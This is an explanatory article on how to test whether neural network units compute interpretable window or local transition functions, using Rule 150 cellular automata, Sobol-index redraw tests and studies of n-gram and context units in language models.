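# Testing whether neural network units compute interpretable functions of local input windows

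## Units, windows and transition functions

A neural network's behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which training adjusts until the network's outputs fit a collection of examples. Nobody writes down the steps that the finished network follows from input to output. Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover them. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define it as the study of a network's inner computations and their translation into algorithms that people can understand. Many findings in the field are claims that one number the network computes follows a short rule. For example, the number might be high when the last two words were "New York", or equal the largest number in the input so far. It is easy to make such a claim and be wrong, so researchers have developed a range of tests.

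Knowing which rule a network follows is useful in practice because it can help someone predict where the network is likely to fail. *DeepBase* (Sellam, Lin and colleagues, 2018) describes a network that completes SQL database queries one character at a time. It predicts the next character correctly 80% of the time on 1,152 queries outside its training set, compared with 1 in 32 for random guessing. A network could reach that accuracy by memorising the possible queries, by using only the last few characters, or by learning parts of SQL's grammar. All three kinds of network might do well on ordinary queries, but they would probably fail in different ways on a query unlike any in the test set.

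Some researchers also want to know whether anyone can completely understand even a very small network. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) released *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, as test cases. The largest one that ARC's researchers think they more or less fully understand has 32 weights. They have put serious effort into another with 432 weights but still don't fully understand it. Language models have billions of weights, and ARC argues that networks with a few hundred will probably have to become easy to understand before anyone can realistically hope to fully understand a language model.

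### The parts of a network

A unit is one hidden neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the total. The result is the unit's activation, a single number for each input to the network, or for each position if the network's input is a sentence or an image. The most common fixed function is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive totals and turns negative ones into zero. Even one ReLU unit can compute a small rule such as logical AND. If x and y are each 0 or 1, then ReLU(x + y − 1) is 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise.

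A layer is a set of units that compute in parallel, and their activations are the inputs to the next layer. A convolution is a layer that applies the same small set of weights at every position in a row or image, so each unit depends on a patch of fixed size.

Language models use a different design, the transformer, which works on tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, the network keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues describe it in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) as the sum of the token's initial representation and the outputs of all the layers so far. Attention takes information from one token's residual stream and adds it to another's, in proportions that depend on the tokens themselves. Ordinary layers of units sit between the attention layers and act on each token separately.

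The term "unit" is meaningful only where a function such as ReLU acts on each number separately. Rotating the axes of the residual stream, and adjusting the neighbouring weights to match, would not change the network's behaviour, so no single coordinate there is special. Even a genuine unit can be hard to describe simply, because a layer can store more features (properties of the input, such as a curve in an image) than it has units. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call this superposition in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A single unit may then respond to several unrelated features, and a one-line rule will cover only some of them.

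### Window functions

A unit computes a window function if its activation at each position depends only on a fixed set of nearby inputs:

a[i] = g(x[i−r], ..., x[i+r])

Here x[i] is the input at position i, r is the radius, and the window holds 2r + 1 inputs. In language models the window stretches backwards only, because these models process each token without access to later ones. "The last two tokens were New York" needs a window of two. The function g is 1 for that pair of tokens and 0 for every other pair, and nothing earlier in the document makes any difference. (Language models do contain units of roughly this kind, known as n-gram detectors.)

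A convolutional layer's architecture determines its window. A transformer with no layers has a window of one because it cannot move information between tokens. Once attention is present, any earlier token may affect a unit, so the unit's window is usually a hypothesis, and a researcher has to show that the unit depends on only two tokens, for example.

The size of the window also limits how thorough a test can be. A window of D inputs, each with M possible values, can take M to the power D configurations. Three binary inputs give 8. The 3 × 3 neighbourhood in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either dead or alive, gives 512. Two tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 give 2.5 billion.

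### Local transition functions and Rule 150

A transition function gives the next state of a system from its current state. It is local if the next state of each part depends only on that part and its neighbours. The standard example is the cellular automaton, a row or grid of cells all updated at once by the same local rule. The formula is the same as for a window function, but the output is a new cell value, so one can apply the rule repeatedly to its own results.

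Rule 150 is a radius-1 cellular automaton on a row of binary cells. A cell's next value is L XOR C XOR R, where L, C and R are the current values of the left neighbour, the cell itself and the right neighbour. This is 1 when an odd number of the three values are 1. A truth table with eight rows defines the whole rule.

| L | C | R | Number of ones | Next value of the cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
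| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The last column, read from bottom to top, is 10010110, which is 150 in binary and gives the rule its name. Starting from a single 1 in a row of zeros, the automaton produces 111, then 10101, then 1101011 (Weisstein, *Rule 150*). A cell's value after two steps could depend on five cells, since each neighbour has its own neighbours, but under Rule 150 the contributions of the two inner neighbours cancel. The value is therefore the XOR of the cell itself and the cells two places to either side. In the same way, a unit with a window of five inputs can depend on only three of them.

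Researchers like to test networks on such rules because they know the correct output for every window. Gilpin (2018), in *Cellular automata as convolutional neural networks*, showed that a convolutional network can represent any cellular automaton exactly. One convolution covers the neighbourhood, and further layers that act on each cell separately turn its output into the cell's next value. Under Rule 150, flipping any one of the three bits in a window also flips the output. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, uses this property to rule out guessing by similarity, because the windows most similar to a given window, which differ from it by one bit, all have the opposite output.

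### Recursive transition functions

A recursive transition function combines the previous state with the new input:

h[t] = f(h[t−1], x[t])

Recurrent networks have this form by construction. They read a sequence one element at a time and carry a list of activations, the hidden state, from each step to the next. In the recurrent AlgZoo networks, the update is h[t+1] = ReLU(W h[t] + V x[t]), where W and V are weight matrices that are the same at every step.

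"The largest number so far" is a recursive function with a very small state. The update is h[t] = max(h[t−1], x[t]), and for the inputs 3, 1, 7, 2, 5 the state runs 3, 3, 7, 7, 7. One stored number is enough. No short window would do: the last two inputs are 2 and 5, and the right answer is 7 only because of an input further back. Change the 7 to a 4 and the answer becomes 5, with the last two inputs exactly as they were. (One of the AlgZoo networks contains a pair of units that together hold this running maximum, at least approximately.)

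A recursive rule can imitate any window rule by storing the last few inputs as its state. To detect "New York", for example, it only needs to store whether the previous token was "New". The reverse is not generally possible. A unit can therefore seem to track a state when it only responds to a window, as Sellam and colleagues found. They trained a 16-unit recurrent network on strings of nested brackets in which digits mark the current depth, and pushed four of the units to signal a depth of 4. These units might have counted the brackets or just responded to the character 4. To find out, the researchers replaced the 4 with another digit in some strings and with an opening bracket in others. Only the bracket changes the nesting, but the activations changed in the same way in both cases. The units had apparently learned to recognise the character 4, which requires a window of only one input.

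### Four claims

If a researcher reports that a unit in a language model "detects New York", the claim could mean any of four things, which papers often conflate.

1. Dependence: the activation depends only on the last two tokens.
2. Rule: on those two tokens it follows the stated rule, so that it is high for "New York" and zero for every other pair.
3. Use: the rest of the network uses the activation as a signal for "New York", for instance to make "City" a more likely next word.
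4. Coverage: the rule accounts for the network's behaviour, so that someone who knew it could work out what the network does after "New York" and how often it is right.

A unit can pass one test and fail another. For example, it might depend on exactly two tokens but also respond to "New Jersey", or it might follow the rule perfectly even though the later layers don't use its output.

Each claim needs a different test. To test dependence, the researcher keeps "New York" in place, changes the text before it, and checks whether the activation changes. To test the rule, the researcher compares the activation with the rule's prediction on every possible window, or on a sample if there are too many. Sellam and colleagues write the rule as a small program, called a hypothesis function, that outputs a number for each character or word. For example, a rule that detects the keyword SELECT outputs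 1 for each of the keyword's six letters and 0 elsewhere. A statistic such as correlation then measures how well the unit's activation matches these numbers. Sometimes the researcher can derive the rule from the weights, which makes the comparison unnecessary. To test whether the network uses the activation, the researcher changes it during a run, for example by setting it to zero, and observes the output. Testing coverage requires a measure of how much of the network's behaviour follows from the rules found so far.

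Kowalska and Kwaśnicka divide the field's methods into those that only observe a network and those that intervene on it. Tests of use are interventions, and correlating a unit with a rule is an observation. Tests of dependence fit this division less neatly, because Kowalska and Kwaśnicka also count changing the inputs as an intervention, even when the network's internals are left untouched.

Coverage is the hardest of the four to establish. The AlgZoo network with 432 weights has 16 units and finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. ARC derived simple formulas from the weights that approximately describe what 5 of the units compute. ARC regards its explanation as incomplete because these formulas were not enough to adequately deduce the 95.3% accuracy from the weights.

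### Why correct outputs are not enough

Agreement with Rule 150 on every tested input does not prove that a network computes Rule 150, or that something inside it takes the XOR, partly because the network may still fail on inputs no one tried. Gray trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, on Rule 150 with one of the eight rows missing from the training signal. The forests got 100% of cases right on the seven rows they had answers for, and between 0.2% and 0.4% on the missing row.

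Rule 150 has only eight windows, though, so one can test them all. Suppose a network passes. That settles what the network as a whole computes on those windows and leaves the units wide open, as two small networks show. Write s for L + C + R, the number of ones in the window. The first network counts:

output = ReLU(s) − 2·ReLU(s − 1) + 2·ReLU(s − 2)

For s = 0, 1, 2, 3 this gives 0, 1, 0, 1, which is Rule 150. The other network has one unit for each window whose answer is 1:

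output = ReLU(L − C − R) + ReLU(C − L − R) + ReLU(R − L − C) + ReLU(s − 2)

The counting network also computes Rule 150, so no test of outputs could tell it apart from the template network, even though only the template network has a unit that detects the pattern 010. No single hidden unit in either network computes the XOR, which appears only when the network adds up the units' outputs. Gilpin makes the same point about larger automata, where a network can match each window against a template or narrow down the possibilities layer by layer, as in a search tree.

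Small changes to the counting network break the other claims while every output stays correct. If we replace ReLU(s) with ReLU(s + z), where z is a cell nine places away, and add another unit that subtracts z before the output, a hidden unit depends on a cell far outside the window. If we instead add a unit with an outgoing weight of zero, it may follow its rule exactly, but the network doesn't use it. The unit ReLU(s − 2) falls short on coverage. It follows a clear rule and the network uses it, but it is 1 for 111 and 0 on the other seven windows, so it cannot explain why the network outputs 1 on three of those seven and 0 on four.

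The AlgZoo work gives little reason to expect trained networks to be tidier than hand-built ones, though in principle they could be. Using what they had learned from a trained 432-weight network, ARC's researchers built a network by hand that does the same task with 99% accuracy. It has 22 units and the trained network has 16, and the researchers could not match most of the trained units to anything in the hand-built network. Gray fitted a formula to two transformers that had recovered the missing row of Rule 150, and its terms showed the structure of XOR. Because several different circuits can compute the same function, he claims only that the transformers compute XOR, and leaves open whether the circuit he found is the only one that could do it.

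## Checking that a unit depends only on its window

If a word forty tokens back can switch off a "New York" unit, no rule about the last two tokens describes that unit correctly, even if the rule fits most of the time. So it makes sense to test first whether the unit depends only on its window. Before starting, a researcher has to decide what counts as the unit, which inputs belong to the window, what kind of input the network will receive, how much outside influence is tolerable, and which data to hold back for the final measurement.

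The choice of test inputs can change the verdict, because a unit may depend on two tokens in news articles and on far more in computer code. Exact independence from tokens outside the window is rare in a language model, so the test usually needs a tolerance, such as "the window accounts for at least 95% of the variance", fixed before anyone sees the results. Someone who searches thousands of units for a local one will find a few that look local by luck, so the final figure should come from inputs that played no part in the search.

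### Choosing the unit

The test works on anything that gives one number per input, such as a single hidden unit, the output of a subnetwork, or a weighted sum of many units, which researchers call a direction.

Superposition is the main argument against studying single units, because it can spread a rule such as "the last two tokens were New York" over dozens of them. Many researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few entries from a long learned dictionary of directions, and hope that these entries will be easier to describe than the units. The sum never matches the original activations exactly, so a result about an entry is a result about an approximation of the layer.

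Until recently, most work on circuits (small sets of parts that together produce a behaviour) assumed that the dictionary's benefits outweighed this drawback. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested that assumption on Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta. The model had to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". They ranked the units by their estimated effect on the choice of verb, kept the highest-ranked ones, and set the rest to their average activation, then did the same with dictionary features. They picked the units on 300 pairs of sentences and measured the result on 40 other pairs.

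About 200 units preserved almost all of the model's preference for the right verb, and the same number of dictionary features did no better. Units looked much worse in earlier comparisons, partly because those comparisons used the layer's output, where the next weight matrix has already mixed the activations together. Circuits built from the activations themselves were about 100 times smaller. A better way of ranking the units closed the remaining gap between units and dictionary features.

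This is a good reason to try single units first, but it doesn't show that any of the 200 follows a short rule. Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many units for a person to interpret easily. When they traced how the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas, the method returned 257 units, and they picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. Still, rescaling the activation of one particular unit was enough to change the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 questions of this kind.

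Older evidence also suggests that some units respond to very few inputs. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) counted how many n-grams (short sequences of tokens) account for at least 95% of each unit's activations. In the largest models studied, one to five tokens were enough for a substantial proportion of units. Such a count is a good way to find candidates, but it can't show that a unit depends only on its window. A unit might activate only on "New York" and still fail to activate on half of the phrase's occurrences because of earlier text.

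### How far away an input can matter

In a convolutional network, each extra layer widens a unit's theoretical receptive field, the window of pixels that can affect its activation. One layer with a 3 × 3 kernel covers 3 × 3 pixels, two such layers cover 5 × 5, and three cover 7 × 7. In general, n layers of width k cover 1 + n(k − 1) pixels along each dimension. Pixels outside this window cannot affect the activation, so one can prove locality from the architecture without testing the unit.

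Most of that region usually has little influence on the unit. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li et al., 2017) measures each pixel's influence as the partial derivative of the unit's activation with respect to that pixel, and calls the region where this is non-negligible the effective receptive field. Pixels near the centre have the most influence because more paths connect them to the unit. For example, in a one-dimensional network of ten convolutional layers with kernels of width two, 252 paths connect the middle input to the unit, but only one path connects each end input. If all the weights are equal, each input's influence is proportional to its number of paths, so influence plotted against position is close to a bell curve.

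The standard deviation of that curve is √(n(k² − 1)/12) for equal weights. With 20 layers of width three, the theoretical field is 41 pixels wide and the standard deviation is about 3.7 pixels, so two standard deviations on either side cover about 15 pixels. Adding layers makes the mismatch worse, since the theoretical field grows in proportion to n and the effective one in proportion to √n.

Training widens the effective field, but it remains smaller than the theoretical field. In a network that Luo and colleagues trained to label street scenes, the top units had a theoretical field of 505 × 505 pixels. The effective field was about 100 pixels across before training and about 150 afterwards. Their image classifier had a theoretical field of 74 × 74 pixels on images of only 32 × 32, so the architecture allowed a unit to depend on any pixel in the image, but the effective field still didn't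 fill the image.

The effective field is a sensible guess at the window, but it needs a test because an input with a small derivative can still influence the unit. A derivative describes only the effect of very small changes. When a ReLU unit's total is negative, its derivative with respect to every input is zero, although a larger change to one of those inputs might switch the unit on.

### Why attention and normalisation make exact locality rare

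Transformers rarely have a hard limit of this kind. An attention layer takes a weighted average over the current token and all earlier ones, where each token's weight is a positive score divided by the sum of all the scores. Every earlier token adds to that sum, so even an irrelevant one slightly reduces the weight on the others.

Normalisation spreads the influence of distant tokens further. Before most steps, a transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Suppose attention adds information about a distant token in a direction that a particular unit gives no weight. The addition increases the overall size of the residual stream, so the rescaling shrinks everything in it and slightly changes the unit's input.

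Some models have layers that restrict attention to the most recent W tokens. Stacking L such layers gives a theoretical receptive field of roughly L × W tokens. MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* argues that the effective field stays on the order of W regardless of depth, because the layers dilute distant information and the residual stream's direct path from layer to layer makes that information's contribution decay exponentially. This argument doesn't establish locality in recent models such as Gemma 3 and OLMo 3, which, as Raschka describes, mix these local layers with global ones. After the first global layer, a unit can depend on any of the preceding text.

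A unit that depends on hundreds of tokens may still have a simple description. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, studied the first layer of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, each with its own weights over the earlier tokens. Gibson showed that one can approximate the attention a first-layer head gives to position i as

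attention[i] = pos[i] · content(x[i]) / Σ pos[j] · content(x[j])

where the sum runs over the current token and all earlier ones. The factor pos[i], the positional kernel, is the attention that position would get if all the tokens were identical. The factor content(x[i]) adjusts it for the token that is actually there. The separation isn't exact, because normalisation mixes position and content, but it typically puts only about 5% of the attention in the wrong place.

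The kernels have three shapes. Some heads attend mostly to nearby tokens, others attend widely with weights that decline slowly, and the rest weight all positions about equally. Each kernel keeps roughly the same shape across the text and depends only weakly on the current token, so one can summarise it as a fixed weighting over positions.

For six of the slowly declining heads, Gibson went a step further. The sum in the denominator of the formula stays fairly stable across ordinary texts, because it averages over so many tokens. He replaced it with values taken from a single calibration text. The six heads' combined contribution to a unit then becomes

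Σ pos[i] · c(x[i])

where c is one fixed number for each token in the vocabulary. For one unit, c is high for "colour", "Labour" and "BBC" and low for "color", "Texas" and "baseball", and the unit distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. Across 1,000 texts, the median correlation between this approximation and the heads' true contribution was about 0.95, and the median share of variance left unexplained was 14%.

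No short window would describe such a unit, and anyone who tested one would correctly reject it. The weighted sum does much better, but it has limits. It consistently underestimated the contribution to a unit for religious text when the input was the Bible, where words such as "the" and "of" are unusually frequent or rare. Gibson also held the current token fixed at "the" in these measurements. The method doesn't cover rotary position embeddings, which Llama and many other models use to represent word order. With these embeddings, a head might favour one token at even positions and another at odd positions, in which case no single weighting over positions would describe it.

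### The redraw test

The most direct test of dependence requires no knowledge of the architecture. We run the network on an input and record the unit's activation, a. We then keep the window fixed, replace everything outside it with newly sampled input, and record the new activation, a′. If the unit depends only on its window, a and a′ are equal for every such pair of inputs, so a single difference larger than rounding error shows that the unit depends on something outside the window.

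Most units in a language model will fail that strict version, so a measure of degree is more useful. The Sobol index of the window is

S = Var(E[a | window]) / Var(a)

Here E[a | window] is the unit's average activation over all inputs with the same window. The index is the share of the activation's variance that remains after averaging over everything outside the window. It is 1 if the window determines the activation and 0 if the unit's average activation is the same for every window.

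Computing E[a | window] directly would take many redraws for every window. Statisticians who study simulation models avoid this with a method they call pick-freeze, which needs only one redraw. As Grandjacques, Janon and colleagues (2014), in *Pick and freeze estimation of sensitivity indices*, set out,

S = Cov(a, a′) / Var(a)

This works because a and a′ share only their window. Once the window is fixed, they vary independently around the same average, so any variation they share across pairs must come from the window. Equivalently, 1 − S is the average of (a − a′)², divided by twice the variance of a.

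The index is easy to check on the altered counting network for Rule 150, where one hidden unit computes ReLU(s + z). If the three window cells and the distant cell z are independent fair coin flips, each contributes the same variance to the unit's output. The window holds three of the four cells, so the index is 0.75.

Estimating one index from n pairs takes only 2n runs of the network (*On-line Pick-Freeze Mirror algorithm for Sensitity Analysis*, 2025), and the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. *Fast pick-freeze estimation of Sobol' sensitivity maps using basis expansions* (2024) recommends estimating the mean and variance from a and a′ together because the resulting estimate has a smaller error.

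A unit can have a low index and still depend on its window, because the index measures whether the window alone is sufficient to determine the activation. Suppose a unit computes the XOR of one bit inside the window and one outside it, and both are fair coin flips. Flipping the bit inside the window always flips the activation, but the average activation is 0.5 whatever that bit is, so the index is 0.

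### Natural and random redraws

Choosing where the fresh draw should come from is harder. Standard pick-freeze assumes that the part that stays fixed and the part that changes are independent. In text they are dependent, so a reader who sees the word "York", for example, can infer a good deal about the rest of the document. Grandjacques and colleagues needed special assumptions about their inputs to handle this kind of dependence.

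One option is a natural redraw, in which the researcher finds another occurrence of the same window in the corpus and uses the text around it. The covariance formula still holds, because the two surroundings are independent once the window is fixed. But the index can overstate how far the unit depends only on its window. For example, a unit might activate on "der Kommission" only when the surrounding text is German. That phrase rarely occurs outside German text, so nearly every natural redraw will also be German, and the index will be close to 1 even though the unit depends on the language of the surrounding text.

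A random redraw puts the window into unrelated text, some of which will be English, and so exposes the dependence. However, the combination may be unlike anything in the training data, so we may learn little about the unit's ordinary behaviour from an odd activation on it. The formula applies only if both a and a′ come from windows in randomly chosen surroundings. If a comes from the original document and a′ from a transplanted window, the two follow different distributions.

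Both indices are worth reporting. The natural index shows how well someone could predict the activation from the window in ordinary text, while the random index comes closer to showing what the unit responds to. If the natural index is near 1 and the random index is much lower, the unit probably uses context that normally accompanies the window, though strange inputs could also produce the gap.

Natural redraws can also help to choose the window. On a fixed distribution of inputs, the index can only stay the same or rise as the window grows, so a researcher can compute it for the last one, two and three tokens and see where it levels off. This soon becomes difficult for text, because longer windows rarely repeat.

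### A worked example with a German bigram

Imagine a unit that outputs 1 when the last two tokens are a particular bigram and the text is German, and 0 otherwise. The bigram ends at 1% of positions. Half of the corpus is German, and the bigram is equally common in both halves, so the window carries no information about the language. (That is convenient for the arithmetic and unrealistic for most real bigrams.)

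The unit activates at 0.5% of positions, so its variance is 0.005 × 0.995 = 0.004975. Its average activation is 0.5 for the 1% of windows that contain the bigram and 0 for all others. The variance of that average across windows is 0.01 × 0.5² − 0.005² = 0.002475. Dividing this by the unit's variance gives an index of 0.497.

The same result follows from counting pairs. Of 100,000 pairs, about 1,000 contain the bigram:

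| First text | Redrawn text | Number of pairs | a | a′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | German | 250 | 1 | 1 |
| German | Not German | 250 | 1 | 0 |
| Not German | German | 250 | 0 | 1 |
| Not German | Not German | 250 | 0 | 0 |

In the other 99,000 pairs both activations are 0, so a and a′ agree in 99.5% of all pairs, even though the activation depends on the surrounding text whenever the bigram appears. A unit that is nearly always inactive will have a high agreement rate almost regardless of what it computes, so for such a unit a high rate is weak evidence of locality. The Sobol index avoids this problem because it measures the disagreements relative to the unit's variance, which is also small.

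On German text alone, the bigram completely determines the activation, and the index is 1. On the other half of the corpus, the unit never activates, so its variance is 0 and the index is undefined. The claim "this unit depends only on the last two tokens" is true of German text but false of the corpus as a whole, so a researcher has to name the input distribution as part of the claim.

A rarely active unit like this one also requires many runs. Only about 75 of 10,000 random pairs would include any activation, so the estimate of 0.50 would have a standard error of roughly 0.06. Sampling more windows that contain the bigram, then reweighting the results, would give a much more precise estimate for the same number of runs.

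### Contextual n-grams in a real model

In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) found a unit in Pythia 70M, a small language model, that activates on German text. A simple classifier using only this unit's activation distinguished German from English with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.97. The researchers fitted such classifiers on 16,000 activations per unit and tested them on another 4,000.

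They then looked for short sequences whose prediction depends on this unit. Fixing its activation at its average value on English text raised the model's next-token prediction loss on German text by more than 10%. On a selected set of 189 German trigrams, the loss more than doubled. Most of that increase came through later layers. They concluded that parts of those layers recognise a trigram and predict how it continues, but only while the German unit is active.

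To check that the last three tokens were what mattered within German, they built each prompt from 20 tokens drawn at random from the 100 most frequent German ones, followed by the trigram. This is a random redraw restricted to one language, like the German half of the worked example. The evidence that the language matters comes from intervening on the German unit inside the network, not from placing the trigrams in English text.

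The study falls short of a full redraw test of a unit. The researchers measured the model's predictions, not the activations of individual trigram detectors, and they report that these n-grams don't correspond to single units. They also chose trigrams on which the German unit had a large effect, so the 189 examples don't show how common such dependence is, and they make no claim about n-grams in general. Later work has focused more on how context units arise than on the n-grams that depend on them. Gibson, for instance, finds units for British spelling, religion or astronomy in GPT-2 Small's first layer largely from the weights.

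A window that is sufficient at one training checkpoint may not be sufficient at a later one, even if the model's predictions have hardly changed. Pythia learned the trigrams and the German unit at about the same time, early in training, but at first its trigram predictions depended little on the unit. Changing the unit raised the loss on German text by only 0.4% at checkpoint 20, compared with more than 10% at checkpoint 100. The model had been predicting these trigrams almost as well before this dependence formed. Quirke and colleagues don't know why it formed, but they suspect that it reduces interference between features in superposition.

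## Testing every possible window

When a window has few possible contents, a researcher can test them all. This gives a truth table for the unit, with one row per window, to compare with the rule's truth table. The researcher needs every row because none can be inferred from the others. For example, three binary cells have eight possible windows and 256 possible rules. If a network matches Rule 150 on seven of the windows, it could still be computing either Rule 150 or the rule that differs from it only on the eighth.

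| Window | Possible windows | Random windows needed, on average, to meet them all |
|---|---|---|
| 3 binary cells | 8 | about 22 |
| 5 binary cells | 32 | about 130 |
| 3 × 3 block | 512 | about 3,490 |
| 5 × 5 block | 33,554,432 | about 601 million |

The last column comes from the coupon collector's problem, the standard calculation of how many random draws it takes to collect a full set. Collecting N equally likely windows takes roughly N(ln N + 0.577) draws. Burtsev (2024) used this formula in *Learning Elementary Cellular Automata with Transformers* to estimate how much data a network needs before every five-cell window has probably appeared. Listing the windows takes fewer tests than sampling them, and the gap grows when some windows are rare. If only a tenth of the cells on a board are alive, a 3 × 3 block of living cells appears about once in a billion blocks, so a random sample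 would almost never include it.

A cell's value after two steps of the Game of Life depends on a 5 × 5 block, which has about 33 million possible contents. Testing a small network on all of them is manageable. A cell's value after three steps depends on a 7 × 7 block, which has about 563 trillion possible contents.

### Trying each window in many surroundings

Testing every possible window doesn't show whether a unit also depends on the rest of the input. In the altered counting network for Rule 150, for example, one unit computes ReLU(s + z), where s is the number of ones in the window and z is a cell nine places away. If the eight windows are tested on a row that is otherwise all zeros, z is always 0 and the unit matches the rule "count the ones in the window" on all eight rows, even though it also depends on z. Testing each window in two random surroundings would almost certainly expose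 this dependence, because the chance that z takes the same value in both surroundings for all eight windows is 1 in 256.

The researcher applies the redraw test to every window on the list, placing each one in many random surroundings and at several positions in the row, and enters its average activation in the truth table. Position matters because many transformers learn a separate representation for each position and may respond differently to the same window at the third cell than at the ninetieth.

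We can only sample the surroundings, because a three-cell window on a row of 101 cells has 2^98 possible ones. If 3,000 random surroundings make no difference to the activation, we can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 would change it. One surrounding is enough for a convolutional unit whose architecture limits its input to the window.

Sometimes input outside the window should affect the result. Burtsev trained a transformer to predict the next state of a 20-cell automaton from the previous ten. The rule differed from example to example, and the test rules never appeared in training, so the network had to infer the rule from the states. It predicted 96% of the cells correctly. In such a network, the same five-cell window should lead to a 1 under some rules and a 0 under others. A 32-row truth table therefore makes sense only if the earlier states come from the same rule for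 every row, and there are about 4.3 billion possible rules.

### Rule 150 with one row missing

Gilpin argues that no network can learn an arbitrary cellular automaton without meeting every window in training, since any window could have any output. Gray tested a case that looks like an exception. He trained two-layer transformers on Rule 150, on rows of 101 cells, and withheld the correct output for one of the eight windows wherever it occurred. (His paper is a single-author preprint.)

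The network had to predict four successive steps, and its predictions for each step became its input for the next. Suppose the missing row is 111, and the network wrongly predicts that the middle cell becomes 0. Training doesn't penalise that error directly, but the wrong cell is part of its neighbours' windows at the next step, and under Rule 150 one wrong input always flips the output. Unless those windows also match the missing row, training penalises the resulting errors, which indirectly pushes the original prediction towards the correct value.

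Gray checked that this indirect information was sufficient by writing the withheld outputs as unknowns in a system of equations. The visible cells determined none of the unknowns with one time step but all of them with two, when there were on average about 31 equations for every 12.5 unknowns. The data implied the withheld outputs even though the network never received them, so the result is compatible with Gilpin's argument.

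A method that guesses from similar windows can't use this information. If the missing row is 010, whose correct output is 1, the votes from the other seven rows are as follows.

| Cells that differ from 010 | Windows | Output under Rule 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110, 000, 011 | 0 |
| 2 | 100, 111, 001 | 1 |
| 3 | 101 | 0 |

If closer windows get at least as much weight as more distant ones, the three votes for 1 cannot outweigh the three closer votes for 0. The same pattern holds whichever row is missing. Gray proves versions of this for nearest-neighbour voting, for several kernel methods (which weight examples by their closeness) and for decision trees, so the random forests that failed on the missing row could not have predicted it correctly.

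The transformers often recovered the missing row, but they needed a lot of training. After 50 passes through the training data, 8 of 80 runs had succeeded. Gray then trained for 220 passes on rows that had failed at first, and 47 of 60 runs succeeded. Those 60 runs don't cover all eight rows, so 47 of 60 isn't a success rate for Rule 150 as a whole. For two of the rows, some runs learned a different rule that was consistent with the training signal.

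Accuracy on the missing row stayed near zero until accuracy on the supervised rows passed about 85%, then rose sharply. Gray's explanation is that a less accurate network makes so many other mistakes that they obscure the errors caused by the missing row.

He tested how much the repeated predictions mattered on another automaton, with a five-cell window and 8 of its 32 rows missing. The transformers averaged 96.7% on the missing rows when each step's predicted probabilities became the next step's input. They averaged 65.5% when he used hard predictions instead, which block the correction from passing back through the steps. Without repeated predictions they averaged 63.1%, about what a bias towards the more common output would give. A convolutional network, which has locality built in, reached 100%.

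### What the fitted polynomial adds

The formula that Gray fitted to two of the transformers was a polynomial in L, C and R, with large coefficients on the products of the cells, as XOR requires. Both transformers got the missing row right every time. With cells coded as 0 and 1,

L XOR C XOR R = L + C + R − 2LC − 2LR − 2CR + 4LCR

For the window 111 this gives 3 − 6 + 4 = 1, and for 110 it gives 2 − 2 = 0.

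His polynomial has eight coefficients (for a constant, three single terms, three pairs and one triple), so it can fit any table with eight rows exactly, including the table for Rule 30 or eight random numbers. The zero error he reports therefore doesn't confirm that the network computes XOR, although he counts it as confirmation. Zero error would be informative only if he had fitted the individual outputs from many different surroundings, because any influence from outside the window would then show up as error.

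The coefficients are a little more informative, but less than they seem. Suppose the network's output score is positive when it predicts 1 and negative when it predicts 0. The coefficient on LCR is then

f(111) + f(100) + f(010) + f(001) − f(110) − f(101) − f(011) − f(000)

where f is the score for each window. If all eight predictions are correct, the four scores with a plus sign are positive and the other four are negative, so the coefficient has to be large and positive. Similar sums force the coefficients on the pairs to be negative. The signs therefore follow from the eight correct answers. The sizes do add something, since they show how evenly the network scores the windows. For an exact multiple of XOR, the coefficient on LCR is −2 times the coefficient on each pair. Gray's interaction coefficients run from −25.3 to +46.1 across the two models, which is roughly that ratio.

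### Ablations and decoding

Gray also set whole layers to zero. Without the first layer, accuracy on the missing row fell from 100% to 20.5% in one model and 13.1% in the other. Without the second layer, it fell to 0% in both. The correct output for this row is always the same bit, so a network that gives a constant output would score either 0% or 100%. A score of 0% means that the damaged network always gives the wrong bit. This shows that the layer is necessary, but the result would be much the same whatever the layer computed.

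The same problem affects his use of the logit lens, a technique that applies the network's final output step to the activations of an earlier layer. Its accuracy was at most 3% on the input representation, 0% after the first layer and 100% after the second. Random guessing would score about 50%, so the 0% reflects consistently wrong answers and does not show that the first layer lacks the information.

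Linear probes, simple models trained to predict a variable from a weighted sum of activations, give better evidence. They could partly decode the neighbours' values after the first layer, but their accuracy on the XOR stayed at chance until the second layer, where it reached 98.4%. A weighted sum of three separate bits can't separate the two outputs of XOR, so the network must have combined the bits by then. Gray also trained random forests on the final activations at a single position, using the six transformers with at least 95% accuracy on the missing row. The forests were 94–100% accurate on that row, though they had been useless on the raw windows. These results are consistent with the first layer mostly collecting the neighbours' values and the second combining them.

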